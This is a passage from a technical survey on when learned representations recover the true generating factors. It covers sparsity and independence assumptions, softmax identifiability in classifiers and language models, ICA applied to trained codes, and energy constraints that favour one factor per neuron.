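Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of sparse connections can fail. If someone records many animals with microphones placed close together, almost every animal will be audible in every recording. A simple mechanism does not guarantee sparse connections either. In their example, the sun's parallel rays all act on shadows in nearly the same way, but every shadow depends on many rays.

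The single disc also fails. Every pixel that changes with the disc's size also changes with its hue, so size is never the only factor that a set of pixels has in common. An axis that changes both hue and size affects the same pixels as one that changes hue alone, so counting non-zero entries does not distinguish the two.

Moving objects cause a different problem. Zheng and colleagues count a factor as affecting a pixel if it does so at any setting of the factors, so two balls that can each roll anywhere both affect every pixel, even if they never cover the same pixel at the same time.

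The number of non-zero entries has no useful gradient for training, so Zheng and colleagues penalise the sum of the entries' absolute values instead. They also penalise the encoder's Jacobian, whereas the theorem concerns the decoder's. Each is the inverse of the other, and the inverse of a sparse matrix is often not sparse. On synthetic data that met the assumptions, the method's MCC stayed stable as the number of sources grew, while the unrestricted model's fell. On drawings of triangles, the method found four axes that appeared to control rotation, width, height and grey level, though the evidence is visual inspection.

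### Scenes made of separate objects

In a scene with several objects, the aim is usually to recover one block of factors per object. Jack Brady and colleagues proved in 2023 that this is possible if no pixel depends on more than one object. Lachapelle and colleagues relax this condition with additive decoders, which build the image by summing one image per block, so two blocks may affect the same pixel as long as their effects are additive.

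Additivity alone does not prevent mixing. Take two blocks of one factor each, with x = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2), and turn the code by 45 degrees. The rival decoder is additive only if its second derivative with respect to both new axes is zero. This derivative equals

½ (f_2''(z_2) − f_1''(z_1)),

which is zero everywhere only if f_1'' and f_2'' are the same constant. The lamps meet this exception because their image is linear in both brightnesses, so an additive decoder can use the turned code. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore also require the decoder to be sufficiently nonlinear. Moving a ball usually changes pixel values in a strongly nonlinear way, so this requirement is more plausible for images of moving objects.

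Matthes and colleagues bring such conditions together under the name mechanistic independence, which describes how factors act on the data without reference to their distribution. They define four criteria:

- *Disjointness*: no pixel responds to two factors.
- *Sparsity gap*: every code that mixes the factors has a Jacobian with more non-zero entries than the best separated code.
- *Mutual non-inclusion*: no factor coordinate's set of affected pixels contains that of a coordinate from another block.
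- *Higher-order separation*: the derivatives of order n that involve two different blocks are zero. For n = 2, this is additivity.

Disjointness implies all the other criteria. A sparsity gap implies mutual non-inclusion if one writes the Jacobian in the sparsest basis that keeps the blocks separate. Additivity implies higher-order separation for every larger n. The criteria compare the affected pixels at one setting of the factors at a time, so balls can roll anywhere without violating them, as long as the balls do not overlap.

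Each criterion allows the blocks to be recovered up to their order and an arbitrary invertible change within each one. The learned decoder must satisfy the same criterion, and each true block must be irreducible, meaning it cannot be split into smaller parts that also satisfy the criterion. If a block can be split, the learner could regroup its parts. For example, if one block contains two separate balls and another contains a third, a code that groups the second ball with the third would fit just as well. The weaker criteria also need extra assumptions. Mutual non-inclusion requires a learned Jacobian at least as sparse as the true one and no unlucky cancellations, and higher-order separation requires a form of sufficient nonlinearity.

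The factors may be correlated in almost any way, as long as each can vary separately around every point in the range. Allowing correlation is an advantage over results that require the factors to be independent.

Real images often violate the stronger criteria. Disjointness excludes shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion. Additivity still generally excludes occlusion, shadows and reflections, and allows transparency only if colours add exactly and nothing refracts the light. Mutual non-inclusion permits limited amounts of all these effects, but fails when, for example, an object is visible only through its reflection. When each block contains one factor, the sparsity gap can fail only if a factor shares more than half of its pixels with other factors, but Matthes and colleagues have no equally simple rule for larger blocks.

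The sparsity gap is reportedly intractable to optimise, so the experiments used a substitute from Brady and colleagues. For every pixel and every pair of blocks, the substitute multiplies the strengths of the two blocks' effects on that pixel, then sums the products. On the five-pixel lamps, it gives 1 for the straight code and 2 for both the turned and the sheared codes, so minimising it correctly picks the straight code. On the closely spaced lamps, it gives 2 for the straight code and 1 for the sheared code, so minimising it wrongly favours the sheared code. With two, three or five blocks, the substitute worked reliably when the blocks shared few observed coordinates, but with more overlap, training was more likely to end in a poor solution.

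### When every factor affects every pixel

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) does not require zeros in the Jacobian. It assumes instead that the factors influence the observed coordinates in sufficiently different proportions. With two factors, size s and hue c, each pixel can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its derivatives with respect to s and c. After rescaling, the points must lie within the diamond |∂x/∂s| + |∂x/∂c| ≤ 1 and spread far enough towards its corners. Roughly, each factor must strongly brighten one pixel and strongly darken another, and the other factors must have little influence on those two pixels.

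Training maximises the volume that the Jacobian spans, measured by log det(JᵀJ), while limiting the sum of absolute values in each pixel's row. Under this limit, rotating the code reduces the achievable volume if some pixels sit at the corners of the diamond of allowed values, such as (1, 0). Turning the code by 45 degrees moves this point to (0.71, −0.71), where the absolute values add up to 1.41. All the derivatives must then shrink by a factor of 1.41 to meet the limit, which reduces det(JᵀJ) to a quarter of its value. If the points filled only a circle inside the diamond, a rotation would not reduce the volume, but the formal assumption excludes this case.

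Under this assumption, the factors can be recovered up to their order and an invertible change to each axis, even if they depend on one another. The assumption requires at least twice as many observed coordinates as factors, and is easier to meet with many more. In synthetic tests with three factors, the average nonlinear R² was 0.90 with 40 coordinates, 0.71 with 10 and 0.55 with 3. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.63, 0.63 and 0.51, so the advantage nearly disappeared when there were few coordinates.

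With five factors and 60 coordinates, the method's MCC in the hardest setting was 0.93, compared with 0.76 for a sparsity penalty, 0.72 for perpendicular columns and 0.66 for the ordinary autoencoder. Its MCC was almost 1 in a simulation of how five regulatory proteins control 178 mouse genes.

These comparisons favour the new method, because Nguyen and Fu designed the synthetic data to satisfy their assumption at least roughly. They also used validation data with known factors to choose the strength of every method's penalty. A user with only unlabelled data could not do that, and the 12,000-model study showed how much such choices can matter.

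### Sharp edges in the mixing function or the density

Some results restrict both the mixing function and the factors' distribution. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the factors form several Gaussian clusters, with no record of which cluster each observation belongs to. The mixing function is an invertible network with leaky ReLU units, so it is piecewise linear, applying a linear map plus a shift in each region of its input. Kivva and colleagues prove that the data determine the network and the factors' distribution up to a linear map. Under slightly stronger assumptions, only the order, scale and shift of the factors remain unknown.

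This helps because, in any region of the data that a single linear rule produces, the density is a mixture of Gaussians. Such a density is analytic, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. Only one set of Gaussians can produce it. So when two models give the same data distribution, their Gaussians must match in that region, up to the linear rules that produced them.

The hidden clusters serve much the same purpose as the recorded segments in time-contrastive learning. If the variances of size and hue change by different amounts between clusters, the rotated code violates the model's requirement of independence within each cluster.

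Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, extends this approach to mixing functions that may jump at the boundaries between regions and may send different factors to the same observation, as |z| does with 2 and −2. Wu makes three main assumptions:

1. No linear change of the factors, with or without a shift, maps the mixture of Gaussians onto itself. A single Gaussian always fails this test, but two clusters are typically enough, usually far fewer than the number of recorded segments that the theorems for auxiliary variables require.
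2. Each piece of the mixing function has a boundary in the data where it alone starts or stops contributing. The function |z| fails here, because both of its pieces start at 0.
3. No two combinations of a cluster and a piece produce the same Gaussian in the data. This holds for almost all parameter values, but the learned model must satisfy it too.

Under these conditions, the data determine the mixing function and the distribution of the factors up to a linear map and a shift. If the factors are also independent within each cluster, and the clusters differ enough, only the factors' order, scale and shift remain unknown. A learner can recover the factors behind an individual observation only if no other factors could have produced it. The theorems cover only data with as many coordinates as factors, and they assume the learner knows the data distribution exactly.

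Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, put the sharp edges in the density of the factors instead of in the mixing function, which is analytic. All the factors have the same known distribution. The main example is the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|z|) and has a pointed peak at 0.

Let h be the map from the true factors to the learned ones. If both sets have this distribution, the change-of-variables formula gives

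Σ_i |h_i(z)| − Σ_i |z_i| = log |det J_h(z)|.

The right side is analytic, so it has no creases. On the left, the first sum has a crease wherever a learned factor is 0, and the second has one wherever a true factor is 0. These creases must cancel, so each learned factor is 0 exactly where one of the true factors is. One can then show that the learned factor equals that true factor or its negative. For the Laplace distribution, only the order and signs of the factors remain unknown. The general theorem also allows a shift.

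The mixing map from the impossibility theorem is not a counterexample here because it uses the Laplace cumulative distribution function, which is not analytic at the density's peak. For a smooth density such as the Gaussian, the same map is analytic and is a counterexample to the identifiability theorem.

However, the guarantee depends on the Laplace density's kink at zero, which no finite dataset can show. If we replace |z| with √(z² + ε²) for a tiny ε, the density looks almost identical but is now analytic. The map from the impossibility theorem then mixes these smoothed factors without changing their distribution, and applying it to true Laplace factors gives almost exactly the Laplace distribution. Analytic networks can therefore mix the factors completely and still match the data as closely as we like. Whether training avoids such networks depends on how hard they are to learn. Manring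 and Huang recognise this problem for factors with bounded ranges.

They report finding several interpretable factors in photographs of celebrities' faces. Their method needs only common smooth activation functions such as tanh, softplus or GELU. Piecewise-linear networks raise the same concern because, with enough pieces, they can also approximate the rivals.

### A few environments and partly sparse mixing

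A learner usually needs 21 environments to recover ten factors, but sparsity can reduce that number. Zheng and Zhang divide the factors into those whose distribution changes with the environment and those whose distribution stays the same. The changing factors may depend on one another. If n_D factors change, then n_D + 1 sufficiently different environments separate them as a block from the rest. The learner can recover each unchanging factor if these factors are independent and satisfy structural sparsity among themselves. For example, if three of ten factors change, four environments are enough to recover those three as a block and the other seven individually.

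In *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) let the environment change all the factors but assume that the factors are independent within each environment. Missing connections between factors and pixels provide extra information. If hue does not affect a group of pixels, those pixels are independent of hue in every environment. When the learned decoder uses as few connections as possible, these independences force many of the possible mixing terms to be zero, which leaves fewer unknowns to determine from the changes between environments.

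The number of environments needed depends on how finely the connections between factors and pixels divide the factors. In Li and colleagues' analysis, if k factors affect one group of pixels but not another, 2k + 1 suitable environments identify each of those factors. For ten factors whose largest such set has three members, seven environments are enough. If every factor affects every pixel, the requirement returns to 21. With too few environments, the learner can still recover a set of factors as a block. Users don't know the connections before training, so they can't calculate how many environments to collect.

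### What the data can contradict

Unlabelled data can sometimes disprove one of these assumptions but can never prove it, because another model that violates the assumption can fit the same images. The last column of the table therefore indicates only whether the data could contradict each assumption.

| Assumption | What remains unknown | Could unlabelled data contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometry; independent factors, at most one Gaussian | Order, sign and shift | Yes. The images must lie on a surface that one could flatten without stretching |
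| Conformal mixing; independent factors, at most one Gaussian | Order, sign, shift and a common scale | Yes, easily so with three or more factors and equally many observed coordinates |
| Perpendicular Jacobian columns; independent factors | Not fully known; mixing is possible for round distributions | Unclear |
| Structural sparsity | Order and a change to each axis | Only indirectly, if no sparse decoder fits |
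| No pixel responds to two objects | Order of the objects and any change within each block | Yes, if no such decoder fits |
| Additive effects, sufficiently nonlinear | Order of the objects and any change within each block | Additivity yes, if no such decoder fits |
| Sufficiently diverse influences | Order and a change to each axis | Hardly, since the condition concerns the true Jacobian |
| Piecewise-linear mixing of Gaussian clusters | A linear map and a shift; under stronger conditions, order, scale and shift | Hardly, since such models can approximate almost any distribution |
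| Analytic mixing of factors with a known, kinked density | Order, sign and shift | No, since a slightly smoothed density gives almost the same data |
| Partly sparse mixing and a few environments | Order and a change to each axis, or a block if environments are too few | Partly. Users can check whether the environments differ, but not which connections are missing |

The assumptions that are easiest to disprove from data are also the ones that realistic images are most likely to violate. An additive decoder cannot reproduce one ball passing in front of another, so the violation will show up as reconstruction error. A flexible model of Gaussian clusters, however, will fit the same images well even if its assumptions are false.

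Training several models can provide a further check. If two models fit the data and satisfy the conditions of a theorem, their codes should agree up to the ambiguity in the table. A larger disagreement means the data violate an assumption or at least one model lacks the perfect fit the theorem requires. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two networks with the same inductive biases can learn the same wrong code.

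## Does training a classifier or language model recover the factors?

Time-contrastive learning trains a network to predict which segment a data point came from. Similarly, an image classifier is trained to predict the class label, and a language model to predict the next word. The label or next word therefore acts as an auxiliary variable, even though people usually train these networks to predict well, not to separate factors.

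Bayes' rule makes the connection exact. For any two labels a and b,

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = log [p(x | a) / p(x | b)] + log [p(a) / p(b)].

The first term on the right is the log-ratio that the theorems on auxiliary variables start from, and the second doesn't depend on x. So a network that outputs the exact probability of every label also determines these log-ratios. A language model has tens of thousands of labels, one for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, while most datasets record far fewer environments.

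### Two networks with the same predictions

Most such networks end in a linear layer followed by a softmax. The network turns x into a code r(x) with M axes, keeps a weight vector w_y for each label y, and outputs

p(y | x) = exp(w_y·r(x)) / Σ_k exp(w_k·r(x)).

The products w_y·r(x) are called logits. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two networks of this form give the same probabilities for every input, and one further condition holds, then their codes differ only by an invertible linear map. The result covers ordinary classifiers, some contrastive methods, and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

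The proof is short. Dividing the probability of label i by that of a reference label 0 cancels the sum in the denominator. Taking logarithms, and marking the second network with a prime, gives

(w_i − w_0)·r(x) = (w′_i − w′_0)·r′(x).

Choose M labels besides the reference, and let the differences w_i − w_0 be the columns of a matrix L, with L′ defined in the same way for the second network. The M equations then become Lᵀr(x) = L′ᵀr′(x). If both matrices are invertible,

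r′(x) = (L L′⁻¹)ᵀ r(x).

The matrix is the same for every x, so a single linear map connects the two codes over the whole dataset.

Roeder and colleagues call the invertibility of L and L′ the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 labels, which a language model easily has but some classifiers don't. ResNet-50, a common image network, has a code with 2,048 dimensions before its last layer. ImageNet's 1,000 classes give at most 999 independent differences, so the predictions leave more than half of the code's directions undetermined.

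Even when the condition holds, the axes may mix every factor. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors. For any invertible matrix A,

(WA⁻¹)(A r(x)) = W r(x),

so a network with the code A r(x) and the weights WA⁻¹ has the same logits as the original.

Suppose a classifier sorts discs into "plain", "large" and "blue", with weights (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the straight code. A disc with size 3 and hue 1 has logits 0, 3 and 1, so its probabilities are about 4, 84 and 11 per cent. Its turned code is (2.83, −1.41), which gives the same three logits with weights (0, 0), (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). More data can't favour either network, and neither can a penalty on large weights or codes, because turning the axes preserves lengths.

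Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real networks match the theorem by finding the linear maps that best align two codes and averaging the correlations between the aligned codes. For networks trained to match patches of small photographs, the average correlation rose with more training data and wider networks. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The codes in the last layer agreed more closely than those in three earlier layers, as the theory suggests. This comparison is only a loose test of the theorem, because the four models have codes of different widths and don't make identical predictions.

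### Directions that the predictions do not use

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop the requirements of diversity and equal width. They prove that two next-word predictors give the same probabilities exactly when the parts of their codes and weights that affect the logits are related by invertible linear maps. The remaining parts can differ in any way. For example, if the disc classifier had a third axis with weight 0 for every label, that axis could hold the square of the size or noise without changing any prediction.

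Researchers often find linear patterns in language models. In many models, for example, the difference between the weight vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that two such differences are parallel, within the directions that affect the logits, exactly when the log-odds of one pair of words are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other pair in every context. This condition depends only on the probabilities, so either all models with the same probabilities have the pattern or none does. In directions that don't affect the logits, the differences may be parallel in one of these models and not in another.

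A similar result holds for questions added to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the part of the code for the text and question that determines the answer is a linear function, plus a constant, of the code for the text alone. If this pattern involves only directions that affect predictions, every model that assigns the same probabilities shares it. A linear classifier on the text's code can then predict how any of these models would answer.

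The straight and turned codes give identical predictions, but only the straight code has axes that each follow one factor, so this is not a shared property of this kind. A shared linear pattern also need not correspond to a meaningful factor. Marconato and colleagues note that the weight vectors for meaningless strings of characters could have parallel differences too.

Real models seem more regular than the theorem requires. Researchers often see parallel differences after using PCA to reduce the code to a few dimensions. Large variation in unused directions would dominate those dimensions and hide the pattern, so it must be small in the models they examined. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that the architecture or training method favours regular solutions.

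### From agreement between networks to the true factors

These theorems compare one trained network with another. They don't mention the factors that generated the data, and two networks could agree on a code that has little to do with those factors. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give the two kinds of agreement separate names and allow a tolerance ε in each:

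- *Statistical identifiability*: for any two codes r and r′ that minimise the loss, some permitted map h makes ‖r − h∘r′‖ at most ε.
- *Structural identifiability*: for any code r that minimises the loss, some permitted map h makes ‖h∘r − z‖ at most ε, where z stands for the true factors.

The permitted maps might be all invertible linear maps, only rigid ones (rotations, reflections and shifts), or only changes of order and sign. The norm is the largest distance over the data, ignoring cases with probability zero. If rigid maps bring the codes from two runs within ε of the true factors, a rigid map also brings one code within 2ε of the other. But inferring from agreement between runs that the codes are close to the true factors requires an assumption about how the data are generated.

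*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) provides such an assumption for classifiers. In its model, the factors form a unit vector z in d dimensions. Each class c has its own unit vector v_c, and the density of z within the class is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a round cluster on the sphere that tightens as κ increases. A continuous mixing function maps each z to a different image. The class vectors must not all lie in one hyperplane, which requires at least d + 1 classes.

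If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ_k exp(κ v_k·z).

The true process is therefore a softmax model, with the factors as its code and κv_c as its weights. The argument that Roeder and colleagues use for two networks also applies to one network and the true process. If the network's code has d axes and the network reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy (the standard training loss for classifiers), then r(x) = Az for some invertible matrix A. The result is the same when an auxiliary variable shifts only the means of Gaussian factors.

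Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with 1,000 samples. The first row of the table is their basic setting, and each of the other rows differs from it in one way.

| Setting | Linear R² |
|---|---|
| 5 dimensions, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 0.998 |
| 10 dimensions | 0.972 |
| 20 dimensions | 0.821 |
| 10 classes | 0.975 |
| Tighter clusters, κ = 50 | 0.655 |
| Laplace clusters (violates the assumptions) | 0.854 |
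| Gaussian clusters (violates the assumptions) | 0.996 |

The lowest score comes from κ = 50, a setting that meets every assumption of the theorem. The data there concentrate around the class vectors, which apparently makes the map hard to learn from a finite sample. The Gaussian clusters violate the assumptions but hardly lowered the score, so the assumptions are a poor guide to which cases will work in practice. Linear R² is the same whether or not the code is rotated, so none of these scores measures whether each axis follows a single factor.

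The team next trained networks to recognise the type of object in several standard image datasets, then used linear regression to predict other factors from the code. The correlation between true and predicted object size in Shapes3D was 0.21 using the raw pixels and 0.99 using the code. The correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.93 for viewing angle, and from 0.44 to 0.71 for one coordinate of a real robotic arm's position.

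These gains are large, but the theorem does not explain them. Shapes3D contains every combination of its factors, so an object's shape provides no information about its size. A classifier that discarded size could predict shape just as well. The dataset also has only four shapes, which could determine at most three directions even under the assumed process. The networks evidently kept information that their task did not require, and they did so because of their inductive biases, not because of the uniqueness of the best solution.

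The last test used ImageNet photographs that people had annotated with attributes such as "darker". Linear classifiers could predict most attributes from the codes of two standard networks significantly better than chance. The classifiers could also predict a few, including "darker" and "brighter", from raw pixels or untrained networks. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that these attributes are probably not the true factors.

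If the true process has a different form, a perfect classifier may recover something other than the factors. For example, if size is Gaussian and the classes differ only in its variance, the network can classify perfectly with a code that loses the factor's sign, as in time-contrastive learning.

### Earlier layers

The softmax theorems cover only the layer just before the output. For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues split the network into an encoder r, which ends at the layer of interest, and the remaining layers g. They assume that every training run ends with the same overall function g(r(x)).

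If g preserves lengths, the codes from two runs can differ only by a rigid map, for the same reason as with isometric mixing functions. The theorem allows g to stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of up to 1 + L. The codes then agree up to a rigid map within

ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c_D and Δ do not depend on L. The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1 per cent and 0.46 for 10 per cent, so the guarantee weakens quickly.

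Nelson and colleagues call this condition mild but admit that it is difficult to test. It seems demanding for classifiers, because if g can shrink distances only by a limited factor, it can't discard any direction of the code, whereas the later layers of a classifier can be expected to discard whatever doesn't help identify the class. The condition is more natural for autoencoders, whose decoders need all the information in the code. In experiments with autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, the codes from different runs agreed better when the decoders distorted distances less.

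### Applying ICA to a trained code

When two codes differ only by a linear map, linear ICA can often remove the difference. Nelson and colleagues propose a simple recipe:

1. Train the network in the usual way and compute its code for each data point.
2. Whiten the codes, which leaves only a rotation or reflection undetermined.
3. Use linear ICA to choose the rotation.

If codes from different runs agree up to a linear map within ε, then after these steps they provably agree up to order and sign within Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ depend on the covariance of the codes and the ICA method. The bound also requires ICA to converge well, and ICA can't determine the rotation within any part of the code that is Gaussian.

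This agreement can occur even when the true factors are dependent, so it doesn't show that ICA has found them. If size influences hue, every run may give the same two independent axes, but one of them follows only the part of hue that does not depend on size. To guarantee recovery of the true factors, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the mixing function nearly preserves lengths, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly. Choosing axes for a trained code is therefore a second identification problem with its own assumptions. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats the search for concepts in a trained network the same way.

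Nelson and colleagues tried the recipe on pairs of networks with the same architecture and data but separate training runs. The table shows the average distance between the two codes after alignment, as a share of the code's diameter. Pythia-160M is a small language model, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier.

| Alignment | Pythia-160M | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Best reordering of axes | 0.219 | 0.382 |
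| ICA | 0.202 | 0.312 |
| Best rigid map | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Best linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

ICA closed 25 per cent of the gap between the best reordering and the best rigid map for Pythia, 40 per cent for ResNet-18, and nearly 60 per cent for masked autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. ICA does this without comparing the two codes, whereas finding the best rigid or linear map requires both. For the language models, the best linear map still left 60 per cent of the error that remained after reordering, though the team describes the models' linear alignment as excellent. The best linear map would leave no error if the two models made identical predictions and met the diversity condition.

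The recipe did better at recovering known factors. On four image datasets, Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders and varied only the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These are the average scores:

| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
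| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

On Shapes3D, ICA raised modularity from 0.34 to 0.79 while explicitness stayed at 0.99. The plain autoencoder had captured nearly all the information about the factors, but its axes did not line up with individual factors. On images of a real robotic arm, ICA raised modularity only from 0.42 to 0.44, below the β-TCVAE's 0.51.

The recipe is attractively simple, but the claim of state-of-the-art results needs some qualification. The scores for the specialised methods come from an earlier paper, and the team used the recorded factors to select models, so the table shows the best case for a user without labels. In 2024, *Tripod* had also reported higher average modularity and explicitness on closely related measures.

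A final experiment used a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A classifier had to tell from the autoencoder's code whether someone had altered a particular gene, and was tested on images from plates absent from its training data. For the gene MTOR, the average score was 0.663 with the original code, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after ICA, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.679. The rotated and ICA codes contain the same information, so the difference must come from the choice of axes, which affects the classifier because its decision trees split on one axis at a time. ICA gave the highest score for all six genes. Because nobody knows the true factors in these images, the experiment can show that the new axes are more useful but not that each follows one biological factor.

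### Predictions that are only nearly equal

The softmax theorems require exactly equal probabilities, which real language models never reach. Marconato and colleagues point out that a softmax gives every sequence of words a positive probability, but some sequences presumably never occur in real text. If so, no model of this form can match the true distribution exactly, however long it trains.

Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues that two models can have almost the same next-word distribution, as measured by KL divergence, and still have very different codes. In the disc classifier with weights (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the codes (10, −10) and (10, −20) both give "large" a probability of more than 99.99 per cent. The probability of "blue" is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the first code and 10⁻¹³ for the second, so the KL divergence between the predictions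 is only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Yet the codes are 10 units apart on the second axis. If this distance varies irregularly from one image to the next, no linear map connects the two models' codes, but the training loss barely changes. Nielsen and colleagues propose a different measure of distance between predictions, under which close predictions guarantee close codes.

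## What would align single features with single factors inside a network?

Even a perfect classifier may have a code that blends the factors linearly, so a single neuron (one axis of a layer's code) can respond to several factors. After training, linear ICA can sometimes find axes that align better with single factors. A network could also learn aligned axes during training, if something penalized blended neurons more than neurons that respond to only one factor.

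### Non-negative neurons with an energy cost

A biological neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that these two constraints together favour one factor per neuron.

In their simplest theorem, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of independent factors plus a constant, the bias. The factors have mean 0, equal variance and the same range, from −a to a. The network's energy is the average squared activity, summed over neurons. The variances of the neurons must add up to a given total, since otherwise the network could minimize energy by setting every neuron's activity to zero.

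Mixing is expensive because of the bias. Without one, a neuron with weights w_1 on size and w_2 on hue would sometimes fall to −a(|w_1| + |w_2|), because independent factors occasionally reach their extremes together. The bias must be at least a(|w_1| + |w_2|) to keep the neuron from going negative. A neuron's energy is its variance plus its squared bias, so the lowest possible energy of the layer is

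total variance + a² Σ_j (Σ_k |w_jk|)²,

where w_jk is the weight of neuron j on factor k. For each neuron, the squared sum is at least the sum of the squared weights, and the two are equal only if at most one weight is non-zero. The given total variance determines the sum of all squared weights. The energy is therefore lowest exactly when no neuron mixes factors.

Suppose size s and hue c are uniform between −√3 and √3, so each has variance 1. The straight code needs a bias of 1.73 on each neuron and has energy 2 × (1 + 3) = 8. The turned code needs a bias of 2.45 and has energy 2 × (1 + 6) = 14. If activities could be negative, neither code would need a bias, and both would have energy 2.

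The result depends on which combinations of factors occur. If extreme sizes never came with extreme hues, so that s and c filled a diamond instead of a square, the turned axes would need the smaller bias and use less energy. Whittington and colleagues use this dependence to explain some puzzling observations of grid cells, which respond to an animal's location, and object-vector cells, which respond to its position relative to an object. In their simulations, neurons formed separate groups for different task variables only when those variables were independent.

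A second theorem covers a network that receives only a linear mixture of the factors and must reconstruct that mixture exactly through a linear readout. The lowest-energy code again has no mixed neurons if the columns of the mixing matrix are perpendicular and equally long. A random matrix comes close to this when there are many observed coordinates and few factors. The theorem allows a factor to occupy several neurons, so the code can be modular without being compact. For example, four copies of a neuron at half its activity, with readout weights half as large, give the same output at the same energy.

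In experiments with six factors, shallow linear networks separated the factors only when the training objective combined non-negativity, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. A sparsity penalty did not separate them. When the inputs were nonlinear, a deep network separated the factors only in its later layers. On Shapes3D, a VAE with non-negative means and a weight penalty generally had a higher mutual information gap than any β-VAE trained in the same study.

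### Enough dimensions, or too few

Zhou and Klindt study the same question for classifiers whose inputs are nonlinear functions of the factors. They assume that the true label probabilities are softmax(W*z), where z holds the n factors. The rank of W*, n′, is the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the labels. The answer depends on whether the network has at least n′ neurons in the layer before its output.

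If it does, every encoder with the lowest possible loss gives the code Az + ν(z), where A is a matrix and ν(z) lies in directions that don't affect the readout's output. This follows from the same log-ratio argument as the earlier softmax theorems. If the layer has fewer than n′ neurons, the best encoder is generally nonlinear.

To see why, suppose the labels "plain", "large" and "blue" have true logits 0, s and c, and the network has a single neuron v with readout weights 0, 1 and 1. With these weights, the loss is lowest if the predicted probability of "large or blue" is correct for every disc, which requires

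v = log((eˢ + eᶜ)/2).

A disc with size 3 and hue 1 gets v = 2.43, while a disc with size 2 and hue 2 gets v = 2.00. The linear code s + c would give both discs the same value. When one number has to encode both factors, the best choice here is a soft maximum of the two.

Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold with n′ = 8 and layers of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 neurons. Below eight neurons, nonlinear encoders fitted the label probabilities better than linear ones for all three distributions of factors they tried. With eight or more neurons, both kinds fitted them almost perfectly.

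Linear recovery still leaves neurons responding to mixtures of factors, whereas neuroscientists have found highly selective neurons, such as one in a human that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. Zhou and Klindt offer an explanation based on non-negativity and energy. In their model, the factors are never negative, and each has an exponential distribution within a class, so small values are the most common and the variance equals the squared mean. They prove that if there are exactly as many neurons as factors, activities are non-negative, and the total variance within classes is constant, the lowest-energy encoder gives each factor its own neuron, up to order and scale.

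Here too, blending raises the average activity. Suppose size (s) and hue (c) both average 1 within a class. The straight code has a total variance of 2 and an energy of 4. The neurons 0.8s + 0.6c and 0.6s + 0.8c have the same total variance, but each averages 1.4, so their energy is 5.92. A negative weight would lower the average but make the neuron's activity negative for some discs.

In simulations with ten random seeds, every network recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear map. Single neurons aligned with single factors only when the factors were exponential and the output was non-negative, and without weight decay this alignment emerged slowly. It persisted under moderate violations of several assumptions, but not when factors could take negative values. The alignment also requires exactly one neuron per factor, which is hard to arrange in a real network because its designers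 don't know how many factors there are.

In real systems, Zhou and Klindt test the theory's implication that selective neurons, if they follow true factors, should have close counterparts in other systems that have learned from similar data. For each neuron, they computed an automated interpretability score and that neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other system.

- Among four image networks, the two measures were positively related in all twelve comparisons.
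- The relation was also positive but weaker among three small language models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama).
- In the visual cortex of two macaques, with 110 and 58 recorded neurons, the correlations were 0.158 (p = 0.099) and 0.135 (p = 0.312), and neither is statistically significant.

The results for artificial networks fit the theory, but shared inductive biases could also explain them.

### When concepts outnumber dimensions

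Interpretability researchers often assume that a language model represents far more concepts than a layer has neurons, so each concept has its own direction rather than its own neuron. These directions form the columns of a dictionary D, and the layer's activation is x = Dz, where most entries of the code z are zero. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero.

For a known dictionary D, every k-sparse code is unique if no 2k columns of D are linearly dependent. Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If the columns for those entries are independent, the entries must all be zero, so z and z′ are the same. If some 2k columns are dependent, splitting the dependence into two halves gives two different codes for the same activation.

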